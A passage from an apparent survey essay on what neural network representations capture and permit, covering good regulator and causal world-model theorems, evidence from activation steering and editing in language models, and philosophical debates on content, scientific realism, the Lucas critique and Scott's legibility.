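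The similarity between models given molecules as text and models given atomic coordinates is harder to attribute to shared inputs. It was higher than the best scores between vision and language models. But the test molecules were small and close to their lowest-energy shapes, so the atoms and bonds listed in the text nearly determined the coordinates. This physical link would be looser for large, flexible molecules. For proteins, the similarity between sequence and structure models was almost twice as high. Related proteins have similar sequences and similar shapes, so both kinds of model would group them even if neither had learned anything about folding. Shi and colleagues therefore suggest comparing each model with a simple map of sequence similarity.

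The potentials did much worse on OMol25, with larger energy errors. Its molecules are mostly larger and less stable than those in the other molecular test set, and unlike the materials most of the potentials were trained on. Similarity between the potentials now depended on model design instead of training data. By two broad measures, their representations were also more alike than on familiar materials, although they had fewer closest neighbours in common. Edamadaka and colleagues conclude that nearly all the models fall back on a representation that leaves out important chemical information. Perhaps the representations still capture simple properties, such as which elements a molecule contains, but miss the details that determine its energy. Agreement between potentials therefore can't replace a check against calculated or measured energies, especially for unfamiliar molecules.

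## From representing a domain to controlling it: theorems and experiments

People often want an accurate representation so they can control something with it. Control can mean changing a model's output by editing its activations, as researchers did with the Othello board. It can also mean acting on the outside world using the representation as a guide, which takes more than good predictions.

### Why good predictions are not enough

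Suppose that low and high air pressure are equally common, and that storms follow 80% of low-pressure days and 10% of high-pressure days. Someone who forecasts a storm whenever the barometer points to low, and calm otherwise, will be right on 85% of days, while someone who always forecasts calm will be right on 55%. But forcing the needle to low doesn't change the air pressure, so the chance of a storm stays at ½ × 80% + ½ × 10% = 45%.

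Now imagine a second world, in which the needle is the dial of a weather machine and turning it to low causes a storm 80% of the time. If the dial points to low on half of all days, both worlds produce the same records: 40% of days have a low needle and a storm, 10% a low needle and calm, 5% a high needle and a storm, and 45% a high needle and calm. As with the discs that were either sorted by colour or lit by coloured lamps, no model can determine from these records which world produced them. Yet forcing the needle to low gives a 45% chance of a storm in the first world and 80% in the second. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) cites a theorem by Bareinboim and colleagues that observations are almost always insufficient to answer every question about interventions.

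Thomas (2025), in *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II*, points out that experiments on the visible variables can also fail to identify the mechanism. Suppose a switch closes a hidden relay and a lamp lights up. In one device the relay powers the lamp, and in another the switch powers the lamp and the relay separately. Flipping the switch has the same visible result in both, and only holding the relay open would reveal the difference. Thomas concludes that models need internal mechanisms that people can edit one at a time. The paper proposes a mathematical framework for these mechanisms but leaves experiments to later work. The argument doesn't show how often trained networks get the mechanism wrong.

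### The good regulator theorem

The best-known argument that control requires a model comes from cybernetics, the study of regulation in machines and animals. *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) describes a regulator that takes an action in each state of a system. The state and the action together determine an outcome, and the regulator succeeds if it minimizes the entropy of the outcomes, H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z).

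To prove the theorem, suppose that in one state the regulator sometimes takes an action that leads to outcome A and sometimes one that leads to outcome B. If A has an overall probability of 0.6 and B of 0.4, the entropy is 0.97 bits. Choosing the first action more often, so that the probabilities become 0.7 and 0.3, lowers it to 0.88 bits. An optimal regulator therefore never mixes outcomes within a state. Any randomness left in its actions has no effect on the outcome, so the simplest optimal regulator's action is a function of the state, which is what Conant and Ashby mean by a model. They acknowledge that equally successful regulators may not be models, but call those regulators unnecessarily complex.

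This is a very weak sense of "model". If a heater runs at full power every day and always brings the room to 40°C, the outcome never varies, so its entropy is zero. The heater's action is also a function of the weather, though a constant one. By these definitions, the heater is both a perfect regulator and a model of the weather. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, also object that a constant function would count. Wentworth's 2021 blog post, *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, adds that the proof assumes the regulator sees the system's state directly, so the regulator has nothing to reconstruct.

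Wentworth then proves a version in which the regulator does need a model. Information arrives in two batches, and the regulator has to store what it needs from the first batch until the second arrives. For example, a captain reads the weather instruments in the morning, writes the shortest possible note, and learns only at noon what the ship will carry. The cargo determines how much risk of a storm is acceptable. If the limit is 50% for every cargo, the captain can just write "sail" or "stay". But if the cargoes vary so much that any difference in the risk would change the decision for at least one of them, the captain has to write down the risk itself, and nothing else about the instruments. In general, the stored information must be equivalent to the probabilities of the system's states given the first batch. This result requires optimal decisions, a reason to store as little as possible,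 and a sufficiently varied set of later tasks.

In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) keep the claim that every good regulator has a model, but change what it means. An observer chooses a set of acceptable states, and the agent is a good regulator if the agent and its environment can stay within that set forever. The observer can then always interpret the agent's internal states as beliefs about the environment, and changes in those states as updates to the beliefs. But another observer might attribute different beliefs to the same agent, and the model may be trivial. The theorem therefore can't show that a particular network has learned anything substantial.

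### Agents that cope with every change

Two more recent theorems assume that an agent has certain abilities and show what an outsider could learn about the environment from the agent's choices. Richens and Everitt consider an agent that makes good decisions even after somebody intervenes in the environment.

A bet on the weather illustrates their method. The bettor sees no instruments and wins by correctly calling "storm" or "calm". We announce that we will force the needle to low with probability q, and otherwise cause a storm directly. With an ordinary barometer, the chance of a storm is 0.45q + (1 − q) = 1 − 0.55q, so the best call changes from "storm" to "calm" once q exceeds about 0.91. With the weather machine, the chance is 0.8q + (1 − q), which never falls below 0.8, so the best call is always "storm". Anyone who watches an optimal bettor at different values of q can therefore tell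 whether the device is an ordinary barometer or the weather machine. If it is an ordinary barometer, they can also calculate the 45% chance of a storm when the needle is forced to low from the value of q at which the call changes.

Richens and Everitt prove that, in general, an observer can use an optimal agent's decisions under all such mixtures of interventions to reconstruct the causal relations and probabilities of every variable that influences the payoff. The only exceptions are finely tuned cases, such as a variable that changes the payoff's spread but not its average. If the agent falls short of the best expected payoff by a small amount δ, the reconstruction errors grow in proportion to δ, and the observer may miss weak causal links.

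The theorem's assumptions are demanding. The agent has to cope with interventions on all the environment's variables, including those it can't observe, although it knows which intervention has taken place. Its decision must not affect the environment, which fits a forecaster or a doctor sorting patients by risk but not a robot. (The authors expect that the proof would extend to such cases.)

The theorem shows that an observer who sees only one decision can recover relations among variables that the decision doesn't affect. This adds something even if one objects that an agent that responds correctly to every intervention has a causal model by assumption. Richens and colleagues raise a similar worry about interpretability research, where they call assuming such behaviour "tantamount to assuming the agent has a causal world model to begin with". The theorem doesn't imply that training will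 produce such an agent. An agent that learned only from the weather records couldn't be sure of betting well after an intervention, because the records fit both worlds.

### Agents that reach distant goals

Richens and colleagues replace unfamiliar environments with unfamiliar goals. Their environment has a finite number of states, each reachable from every other, and fixed probabilities for what each action leads to. The agent sees the full state. Its goals are sequences of up to n steps, or a choice between such sequences, and for each goal its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. The theorem concerns P, the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. An observer can calculate an estimate P̂ from the agent's choices alone, with an error of at most

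|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

The observer gets this estimate by offering the agent choices between incompatible goals. Suppose a door opens on 70% of pushes. The observer asks a robot either to press a red button and then get the door to open at most k times in 100 pushes, or to press a blue button and then get it to open more than k times. A competent robot presses blue when k is low and red when k is high, so the observer can estimate the probability from the switch near k = 70.

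For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.075 for goals with 100 steps and 0.0075 for goals with 10,000. The bound is useless for single-step goals, and a second theorem shows that a better proof couldn't fix this. If an agent only pursues goals that its next action must achieve, even perfect choices reveal nothing about the probabilities, because the agent can choose the best action without knowing how likely it is to work.

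In a test with 20 states and five actions, every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. The simplified extraction method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which fell as the agents mastered longer goals. This result is encouraging, but the environment was tiny and fully visible.

Richens and colleagues note that the theorem proves that the agent's choices encode a model, not that the agent plans with it. An observer calculates this "world model" from many of those choices, so a linear probe may not be able to read it from the activations. The model may also lack some causal information. If turning the needle is one of the agent's actions, P includes the effect of turning it. But if no action moves the needle, an agent can reach all its goals without knowing whether the needle affects the weather. Coping with new environments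 therefore requires strictly more causal knowledge than reaching new goals in a familiar one.

### Planning in a rotated code

Klindt and colleagues start from the representation instead of the agent's behaviour. Their recovery theorem for LeJEPA leaves a rotation or reflection Q undetermined, and a further theorem concerns when this matters for planning. A planner looks for the series of actions with the lowest total cost, using either the true latent variables z or the learned code Qz. If rotating the state never changes the costs, the planner chooses the same actions and expects the same total cost in both cases.

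Taken literally, this condition allows only costs that depend on the action and on the state's distance from the origin. A planner can also aim for a goal away from the origin if it rotates the goal along with the state. Encoding a picture of the goal with the same network does this automatically, and the rotation preserves the distance between the codes for the state and the goal.

Many practical cost functions don't meet the condition. Suppose that moving a robot arm's shoulder by one unit has a cost of 4, moving its wrist by one unit has a cost of 1, and both costs grow with the square of the movement. If the code is rotated by 45 degrees and the planner applies the same weights to its two numbers, each one-unit movement has a cost of ½ × 4 + ½ × 1 = 2.5, so the planner no longer favours moving the wrist over the shoulder. An engineer could correct the weights, but would first need to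 find the rotation, for example from labelled pictures.

The theorem also assumes that the planner has the correct effects of every action, expressed in the learned code. Klindt and colleagues write that these effects "must still be learned". Even if a code represented the air pressure, the needle's position and the weather perfectly, a planner would still need to learn that turning the needle doesn't change the weather.

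They tested the idea on the simulated two-joint arm. For 30 random pairs of start and goal positions, they encoded both pictures, drew a straight line between the codes and retrieved the picture whose code was nearest to each point on the line. They then measured the length of the path in the true joint angles, on a scale where 1 is the shortest possible. With the network trained on Gaussian data, the paths were statistically indistinguishable from those planned directly in the joint angles. With the network trained on recorded movements, they were longer. Across all the models, the paths became steadily shorter as the R² for linear recovery rose.

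Geometry partly explains this trend, since a straight line in the code is also straight in the joint angles if the two are linearly related. The test confirms that a twisted code produces roundabout paths, but it doesn't involve choosing motor commands, so it provides little evidence about the harder problem of learning what actions do.

### Finding a fact and changing it

Editing a language model is much easier than acting on the world, because a researcher can change any activation or weight and rerun the model. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase et al., 2023) tested whether finding where a model stores a fact helps researchers choose where to edit. It used causal tracing, which garbles the input and then restores the original activations at one place at a time to see which of them bring back the right answer. The results did not show which layer to edit to replace a fact. In one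 variant of the task, they were related to editing success, but the choice of layer predicted success far better.

The reverse inference also fails, since a successful edit at one location does not show that the model encodes the edited concept there. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) studied truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads. They used probes to pick the 16 heads that best separated true from false answers. Adding the usual steering vectors at these heads made the answers more truthful, and worked much better than adding them at random heads. This difference looks like strong evidence that the 16 heads encode truthfulness.

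But the usual vectors come from the same activations as the probes, which puts heads with low probe scores at a disadvantage. Wang and Veitch therefore trained the best possible edit for each set of heads. At the 16 chosen heads, it worked about as well as fine-tuning across all the heads, but it often worked just as well at 16 random heads. They then edited 24 random heads one at a time, and five of these edits were as effective. None of those five heads had a high probe score. Truthfulness can't be located in each of these places alone, so an edit can succeed at a place with no special connection to the property.

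### Steering compared with prompting

Someone who only wants to change a model's output can ask for the change in the prompt instead of intervening on the model's representations. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches on Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, using 500 concepts for each of the four layers tested. Another language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for how well it included the concept, how well it followed the instruction and how fluent it was. The overall score was the harmonic mean of these ratings, so a zero on any of them made the overall score zero.

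Prompting worked best for producing a concept, followed by fine-tuning. Sparse autoencoders did worse than adding the difference between the average activations with and without the concept. For detecting a concept, methods that use the activations did best, including this difference of averages. A direction can therefore be very good for detecting a concept but only moderately good for producing it.

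Sparse autoencoders scored poorly partly because of how researchers had chosen and labelled their features. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, used labelled data for both steps and got scores close to those of LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes little compute, on the same benchmark. This result is better evidence that sparse autoencoders are useful for steering than that they find the right features without supervision.

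How well steering works also depends on what researchers try to steer. In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), steering scored 90.8 for personality traits, slightly above the 87.9 that Llama 3.1 8B achieved with prompting. For imitating public figures, steering scored 51.4, compared with 89.1 for prompting. The paper explains the gap by arguing that steering can strengthen tendencies the model already has but struggles to supply knowledge that is not active in the context. This is plausible, but a single added vector may instead be too crude for an imitation that requires many facts.

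Even for one concept, the right steering strength varies from input to input. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) cites several studies in which a fixed strength was too weak for some inputs and too strong for others. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) attributes this variation to geometry that differs between inputs, even if the concepts themselves are linear directions. A failed attempt at steering is therefore poor evidence that the model lacks the concept.

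### When an edit changes what the model computes from

Successful steering is ambiguous in a different way, because the added vector may change a variable that the model uses or just push the output towards the desired answer. To see how to tell these apart, suppose a model is keeping track of a switch that is off, and a researcher edits its activations to represent "on". If the edit changed the variable, the model should answer "on" after the instruction "leave it" and "off" after "flip it". A vector that only favours the answer "on" would produce "on" both times.

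In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) ran a more complicated version of this test. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to follow a series of moves and write down the state after each one. Part of the state was a hidden bit that depended on the order of the moves. They then edited the activations at the token for this bit, without changing the written text, and checked the model's next prediction.

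In the two versions of the task, the prediction matched the result of applying the real next move to the edited state in 80% and 91% of cases. Equally complex edits in random directions did so in about 2%. When the researchers changed the next move, the prediction usually changed to match. They also pasted in activations from a different sequence in which the same state had led to a different result. In the first version, the model followed the current move in 80% of these cases and the pasted sequence's continuation in 20%. This is strong evidence that the edit changed a state the model uses in its computation, though this model had learned to write out its states.

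They compared this with function vectors, a common steering method. Each prompt gave ten examples of a task, such as translating English words into Spanish, but with the answers shuffled. For the function vector, the researchers averaged the output of selected attention heads over correct prompts and added the result to the activations for the shuffled prompt. Shuffling the answers weakens the model's preference for the right answer, and the table shows how much of that loss each intervention reversed, with a score of 1 matching the effect of the correct prompt. Qwen was tested on changing present-tense verbs to the past tense, and Llama on the translation.

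| Intervention at one layer | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the activation from the correct prompt | 0.014 | −0.015 |
| Add the steering vector, scaled to the natural difference | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| Add the steering vector at full strength | 0.544 | 0.824 |
| Add one of four other directions at the same full strength | 0.175 to 0.665 | −0.316 to 0.085 |

At full strength, the vectors were 77 times as long as the typical natural difference between the two prompts in Qwen, and 26 times as long in Llama, so steering worked in both models without recreating the activation that the correct prompt produces at that layer. In Qwen, three of the four other directions worked better than the vector for the task. In further tests, the researchers kept the task but gave its answers new labels. The unsteered models adapted to the new labels, but part of the steering effect stayed with the old ones,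 as we would expect if steering pushed the models towards particular words.

The failure of the copied activation is harder to interpret because Shih and colleagues replaced the activation only at the last token. The shuffled examples earlier in the prompt stayed in place, so later layers could use the wrong pairs again. In Othello-GPT, too, an edit at one layer often didn't last. The model may well represent the task across several tokens or layers. The researchers also tested only one task and one layer per model, and they chose that layer because steering worked well there.

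Steering therefore supports a claim about what a representation encodes if a change of natural size is enough to produce the effect, if other directions of the same size don't produce it, and above all if the effects vary correctly with what comes next. The Othello edits meet the last condition, because the network's moves changed to fit each altered board. A large vector that makes a model more cheerful or more truthful may be useful, but by itself it is evidence only that the output can be pushed that way. *From Weights to Activations* (2026) points out that steering can work even if linearity is only approximate or local, so successful steering doesn't confirm that the concept is a straight line in the activations either.

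Even an edit that passes every test is evidence only about the model. If a network forecasts storms from barometer readings, changing its internal variable for the needle from high to low should raise the chance of a storm it forecasts, but turning the needle of a real barometer would not change the weather.

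## Philosophical disputes over what representations refer to and what they permit

In a network that forecasts storms from images of a barometer, a variable that changes with the needle's position also changes with the air pressure that moves the needle and the pixels that show it. Calling the variable "the needle" assumes that it represents the needle rather than the pressure or the pixels. Philosophers use the term "content" for what a representation is about, and they disagree over what determines it.

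### Dogs, foxes and flies

The simplest theory is that a state is about whatever causes it. Suppose dogs cause a certain state in someone's brain, and one dark evening a fox causes it too. The person seems to have mistaken a fox for a dog, but if the state is about whatever causes it, it means "dog or fox" and the person made no mistake. This is the disjunction problem, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* traces to a 1984 paper by Jerry Fodor. The skin lesion network raises the same problem. If one of its units responds both to malignant lesions and to rulers, it might represent malignancy and sometimes be wrong, or represent "malignant or next to a ruler" and always be right. A probe measures only correlation, so it can't show which is true.

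One remedy is to count only causes that operate in normal conditions, such as good light. This may exclude the fox, but not the image of the dog on the retina, which also causes the state in good light.

Teleosemantic theories instead explain what a state represents by its function. On Fred Dretske's version, a state represents what it has the function of indicating, so an error is a failure to perform that function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) describes Dretske's own test case, marine bacteria that are harmed by oxygen. Tiny magnets inside them point to magnetic north, which leads them down into oxygen-free mud. A bar magnet can draw them upward, where oxygen kills them. The magnets are in error if their function is to indicate oxygen-free mud, but not if it is to indicate the local magnetic field.

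Ruth Millikan determines what a state represents by looking at the mechanism that uses it. When a small, dark, moving object triggers a signal in a frog's visual system, the frog's tongue shoots out. Natural selection preserved this mechanism because it caught food, so on her account the signal means "food here", and a frog that snaps at a pellet has made an error. Critics object that an infected fly doesn't help a frog either, so the content should be "uninfected food". Millikan replies that the frog's eyes receive no information about infection, so they can't have the function of signalling it. Philosophers have proposed many ways to make content determinate, but according to *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, the consensus seems to be that none is convincing.

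### Content for systems that learn

Neural networks did not evolve, so a theory that derives content only from natural selection would imply that their states have none. Donald Davidson's "Swampman" thought experiment raises the same difficulty for people. Lightning strikes a swamp and by chance assembles an exact copy of a human being, which behaves like the original but has no history that could give its states a function.

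Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, allows functions to come from more recent history. An outcome is a "task function" of a system if the system produces it robustly, from varied starting points and despite disturbances, and does so because of natural selection, learning from feedback, or the outcome's contribution to keeping the organism alive. Deliberate design also counts, but content that comes from design depends on the designer's mind.

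Shea illustrates this with a simple machine that moves along a line. Suppose its power source is at position 10. One register, r, tracks the machine's position, another holds the target, t = 10, and the motor runs until t − r is zero. The machine learned its target by keeping the value of t that once led it to the power source. If a fault now adds 2 to r, the machine stops at position 8 and its battery runs down. We can explain this failure by saying that r misrepresented the machine's position. An identical machine thrown together by an earthquake would move the same way, but at first nothing would count as success or failure for it. It could acquire content later by learning from feedback.

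Training is also learning from feedback, so networks can have content on Shea's theory. It is harder to say what that content is, because it depends on what the feedback rewarded.

### Facts about Poland and facts about text

In a well-known objection to language models, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagine an octopus that taps a telegraph cable between two islands and learns to imitate the messages. It can produce sensible replies about coconuts without ever having encountered one. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) reply in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that most people have never encountered enriched uranium, yet can think about it because others have told them about it. A language model could be connected to coconuts through testimony in the same way.

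They accept that a causal link of this kind isn't enough, because the model also needs a standard of correctness that involves the world. Williams (2025) illustrates this in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* with a case in which Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków and hardly anyone hears about it for a while. A model that still gives "Warsaw" as the capital has failed if its task is to answer questions about Poland, but succeeded if its task is to predict what people write next. Ordinary pre-training rewards only the prediction, so it treats a false but common continuation as correct.

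Williams, like Coelho Mollo and Millière, thinks that later training on human ratings can change the task, because raters judge whether the answers are true. This solves only part of the problem. A rater who had not heard about Kraków would also reward "Warsaw", so one could say that the training rewards agreement with raters' beliefs. Those beliefs come between the fact and the reward, much as the retinal image comes between the dog and the brain state. But pupils also learn from teachers who are sometimes wrong, and we don't usually conclude that what they learn is only about their teachers.

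Coelho Mollo and Millière see no obvious way that learning to match pictures with captions could give CLIP a function that involves the world. On their theory, a chatbot trained only on text and human ratings might therefore refer to things in the world when CLIP does not. Othello-GPT might also refer to a board, even without human ratings, because learning the rules of the game is the most efficient way to predict the moves.

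Williams also sets two conditions for a matching structure, such as a map or a circle of months, to count as a representation. Later processing must respond to the internal relations, and the system must succeed because those relations match the ones outside it. Williams requires both because matching structures are easy to find. Distances between states in a frog's brain might happen to match distances between asteroids, but the match would explain nothing about how the frog catches flies.

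There is some evidence for the first requirement. Merullo and colleagues found that language models turn "Poland" into "Warsaw" partly by adding a vector, and that adding the same vector to "China" favours "Beijing". The intervention had no effect in 37% of cases. For the second requirement, researchers would also have to show that models answer correctly because their representations match the world, and not just because they match word statistics.

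### What convergence leaves open

Landau and Keren use these theories in *The Concept of Representation in ML* to criticise the Platonic Representation Hypothesis about converging models. Even a perfect similarity score between two networks trained on the skin photographs would not settle whether their shared cluster means "malignant" or "malignant or next to a ruler". Landau and Keren conclude that anyone who infers the structure of reality from convergence must first explain what gives the representations their content. That explanation would have to identify which internal states carry the content, how later processing uses them and how they contribute to success or failure.

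They also suggest that the chance similarity Gröger and colleagues found in larger models shows that the disjunction problem matters in practice. But chance similarity is a separate problem, and correcting for it doesn't settle what the representations refer to.

A defender of the hypothesis can instead make the weaker claim, which Landau and Keren themselves describe, that the models converge on a shared statistical model of whatever generates their observations. This claim doesn't require a theory of content, but unlike the original hypothesis, it doesn't imply that agreement between models means they represent the world accurately.

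A position between the two treats the claim that a network recovers a latent variable as a claim about a match that researchers can test. A column of mercury tracks temperature whether or not it represents temperature in the philosopher's sense, and researchers can check the match with a different instrument. On this view, the claim of recovery does not need a theory of content. Such a theory becomes necessary when someone says that a network is mistaken, because a state can be mistaken only if it is supposed to match something.

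### Successful theories that were false

Huh and colleagues connect their hypothesis to convergent realism, the view that successful scientific theories get closer to the truth over time. The usual argument for realism is that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories weren't at least close to true. Laudan (1981), in *A Confutation of Convergent Realism*, replied that many successful theories were about things that don't exist. Chemists explained burning by the release of phlogiston, and physicists explained heat as a fluid called caloric and thought light travelled through an ether. Laudan claimed that for every successful past theory whose central terms we still think refer to something real, one could find half a dozen whose terms we think don't.

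If Laudan is right, neither prediction nor agreement is enough to establish that a theory is true. Nineteenth-century physicists largely agreed about the ether, partly because they worked from the same data and assumed that waves need a medium.

Realists can answer that some of the theories on Laudan's list were not very successful, or that the parts responsible for the success survived. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism and Theory Change in Science* presents the question of what survives as central to the debate. But we usually identify the surviving parts with hindsight, and a physicist in 1850 would probably have listed the ether among the indispensable parts of optics.

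Structural realists think that the equations survive when one scientific theory replaces another. John Worrall argued this in *Structural Realism* (1989), using Augustin Fresnel's theory of light. Fresnel believed that light was a vibration of an elastic ether, and derived how much of it a surface reflects. For light that falls straight onto glass with a refractive index of 1.5, the share is ((1.5 − 1)/(1.5 + 1))², or 4%. James Clerk Maxwell's theory gives the same formula, although it describes light as a wave in the electromagnetic field. On this view, Fresnel got the structure of light right even though he was wrong about what light is.

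Structural realists and representation learning researchers both claim to recover relations and not the things themselves, so structural realism seems a natural fit for the field. The mathematician Max Newman raised a serious objection to this kind of claim in 1928, in a reply to Bertrand Russell. Suppose all we know about a domain is that its members stand in some relation with the structure of a ring of four, like the seasons. Any four objects can be related this way. Four coins, for example, form a ring if we list their names and call two coins "linked" when they are next to each other in the list or at opposite ends of it. We therefore learn only that the domain has enough members.

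Newman's objection depends on the freedom to choose the relation afterwards. For the months, researchers fixed both relations in advance, comparing distance between vectors with order in the calendar. Twelve names can be arranged in a ring in about 20 million ways, ignoring rotations and reflections, so a match with the calendar is far from trivial. A very flexible probe, however, allows something like the freedom Newman's objection needs, which Hewitt and Liang measure with randomised labels.

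A structural realist can reply by restricting structure to natural or causal relations. But this gives up the claim that we know only structure, since we must also know which relations qualify. This is a minor problem when the domain is the calendar or an Othello board, whose relations people know independently. It is more serious when a model is supposed to have found a structure nobody knew about, because there is no independent relation to compare it with until someone does further experiments.

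### Using something as a reason to believe in it

In *Representing and Intervening* (1983), the philosopher Ian Hacking argued that philosophers had paid too much attention to theories and too little to experiments. His example was a search for quarks in which physicists changed the electric charge on a small niobium ball by spraying it with electrons or positrons. Hacking thought the best reason to believe in electrons is that people can use them to investigate something else. This partly avoids Laudan's objection, because physicists can keep using electrons in experiments even when theories about them change.

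But people have also had practical success with things that don't exist. An eighteenth-century chemist who believed in caloric, a supposed fluid of heat, could transfer it from hot iron to ice and measure the amount by how much ice melted. Hacking could answer that the chemist was really transferring heat, and that the procedure didn't depend on heat being a fluid. This is a good answer, but it means that successful manipulation gives us reason to believe that something with the right effects exists without establishing that our description of it is correct.

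Interventions on language models have the same limitation. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) discusses a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in different languages and in pictures. When researchers fixed the feature at ten times its normal maximum, the model described itself as the bridge. Beckmann and Queloz take this as evidence that the feature works like a concept that the model uses. As with oversized steering vectors, the model's behavior at such a high activation is weak evidence of what the feature does in ordinary use. Their better evidence is that the feature activates most strongly only when the bridge is in the input, which makes it less likely to be a feature for bridges or landmarks in general.

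### Whether a world model amounts to understanding

Beckmann and Queloz describe understanding as grasping connections and distinguish three levels. Conceptual understanding connects different descriptions of the same thing, as the bridge feature does. State-of-the-world understanding connects such features into facts and keeps track of changes. Principled understanding replaces many memorised facts with a compact rule that unifies them. They cite "grokking" as a sign of principled understanding. In grokking, a network memorises its training data for a long time, then suddenly succeeds on new examples while its internal workings become simpler.

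Othello-GPT is their main example of tracking a changing world. In their own plot of the directions that linear probes use for the 64 squares, neighbouring squares lay next to each other, roughly as on a board. They warn that earlier researchers had found a weaker version of this pattern with random projections of the moves, so some of it may come from the method.

In the championship version of Othello-GPT, distant squares affect the top-rated move, which Beckmann and Queloz interpret as a grasp of how the parts of the board depend on each other. But this version represents the board less accurately than the other version does, so it may have learned which moves experts tend to play in familiar positions without understanding why.

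*Beyond World Models* (Gupta and Pruthi, 2026) argues that even an accurate world model can fall short of human understanding. It borrows Douglas Hofstadter's thought experiment of a computer made of dominoes that spring back up after falling. To test whether 641 is prime, someone places 641 dominoes in the input section and tips the first. Dominoes fall along one branch if the machine finds a divisor and along another if it doesn't. A model that tracks every domino can explain that a particular one in the divisor branch never fell because none of its neighbours did, but the better explanation is that 641 is prime.

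Their other cases are proofs and physical theories. Henri Poincaré observed that someone can check every step of a proof without seeing why the steps come in that order. And a person who can picture electrons jumping between orbits in Niels Bohr's atom has missed the point of the theory if they don't know that Bohr was trying to explain why atoms emit light only at certain frequencies. This last case seems to mix understanding how the theory explains the frequencies with knowing that Bohr set out to explain them. A student could understand the explanation by deriving the frequencies from the orbits, without knowing which problem Bohr started from.

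One reply is that a world model can include abstract states, such as "641 is prime". Gupta and Pruthi object that this makes the idea unfalsifiable, because one can always add another state to cover a failure. That would be true if researchers merely assumed the states were there, but they can test for them. If a network that predicts the dominoes represents primality, it should predict the right branch for numbers it has never seen, and editing that variable should change its prediction. The board in Othello-GPT is already an abstraction from the list of moves, and the same tests could have failed to find it.

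The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Gupta and Pruthi argue that having a world model is not enough for understanding, but they don't deny that AI models can understand. A network that had replaced memorised domino patterns with a test for divisors would have the principled understanding that Beckmann and Queloz describe. This would largely answer the domino objection but not Poincaré's, because a compact rule for getting answers doesn't explain why someone would construct a proof one way rather than another.

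### When the domain responds

Someone who wants to act on a description needs to know whether it will still be accurate afterwards. Someone using a barometer might mistake a sign of the weather for its cause. In economics, even a causal relationship can disappear when a government relies on it. Robert Lucas made this argument in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), and economists call it the Lucas critique.

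One of Lucas's examples was the trade-off between inflation and unemployment. Suppose that unemployment u depends on how far inflation π exceeds the inflation people expected, πᵉ (all in per cent):

u = 5 − 0.5(π − πᵉ)

Surprise inflation lowers unemployment because, for example, firms mistake a general rise in prices for stronger demand for their own products. If people have expected 2% inflation for decades, records of unemployment (u) and inflation (π) will fit the line u = 6 − 0.5π very well. A government that relied on this line could reduce unemployment to 3% by raising inflation to 6%, but only until people came to expect 6% inflation. Unemployment would then return to 5%, with inflation still at 6%.

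An experiment might not expose the problem. A single unannounced rise in inflation to 4% would lower unemployment to 4%, as the line predicts. The relationship fails only when the rise becomes a policy that people can anticipate. To fix this, Lucas proposed modeling how people make decisions, starting from preferences and technology that don't change with the policy.

The critique shows that a model can fail in this way, but not how badly a particular model will fail. If people hardly notice a small change of policy, the old line may keep predicting well for years, and Lucas accepted that such models could forecast well in the short run. Preferences and technology can also change in response to policy, so the deeper model may not be stable either.

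Hacking described a different kind of response, which he called a looping effect. When experts classify people, the people may change because of the classification, and the experts then have to revise it. In one of his examples, American psychiatrists began to diagnose multiple personality more often in the 1970s, and patients, who had at first shown two or three personalities, showed an average of about seventeen within a decade. The people in Lucas's example still want the same things and change only what they expect, whereas in Hacking's the kind of person being described changes.

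Hacking contrasted such kinds with things like quarks, which don't change because of what people call them. Critics have pointed out that bacteria also change in response to human action, by becoming resistant to antibiotics. Hacking could reply that bacteria respond to the drug and not to the description. The distinction makes little difference to someone who wants to control the domain, because the old description stops working either way. Not every classification of people has a looping effect. Telling people their blood group doesn't change it, but telling teachers that a child belongs to the "high risk" group in the Cypriot preschool data might well change how they treat the child. Anyone who predicts a looping effect therefore has to identify how the label would change behaviour.

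### Whether an accurate map gives anyone the right to govern

James Scott's *Seeing Like a State* (1998) warns against governing from simplified descriptions. Scott argued that states make societies "legible" by introducing standard measures, permanent surnames and maps of land ownership, and then try to make reality fit the records. In the eighteenth century, foresters in Prussia and Saxony began to calculate a forest's timber yield from tables based on a standard tree. Their successors replaced mixed forests with rows of same-age spruce. The first crop grew well, but later ones often did badly, because clearing the undergrowth and dead wood had damaged the soil and the life that depended on it.

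Scott argued that simplified maps led to the worst disasters, such as Soviet collectivisation, only when combined with great confidence in scientific planning, a state willing to use force, and a society too weak to resist. He recommended small, reversible steps and respect for the practical local knowledge that simplified records leave out.

Melissa Lee and Nan Zhang defend legibility in *Legibility and the Informational Foundations of State Capacity* (2017). Everyone benefits from roads and courts but would prefer that others paid for them, so a state that knows little about its people struggles to collect the taxes to fund them. Lee and Zhang measured this knowledge partly by how accurately national censuses record people's ages. A defender of policy based on models can add that Scott chose to study failures, and that a government without an explicit model still acts on assumptions, which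 are harder to criticise because nobody has written them down. These are good reasons to use models, and they are compatible with Scott's advice to proceed in small steps.

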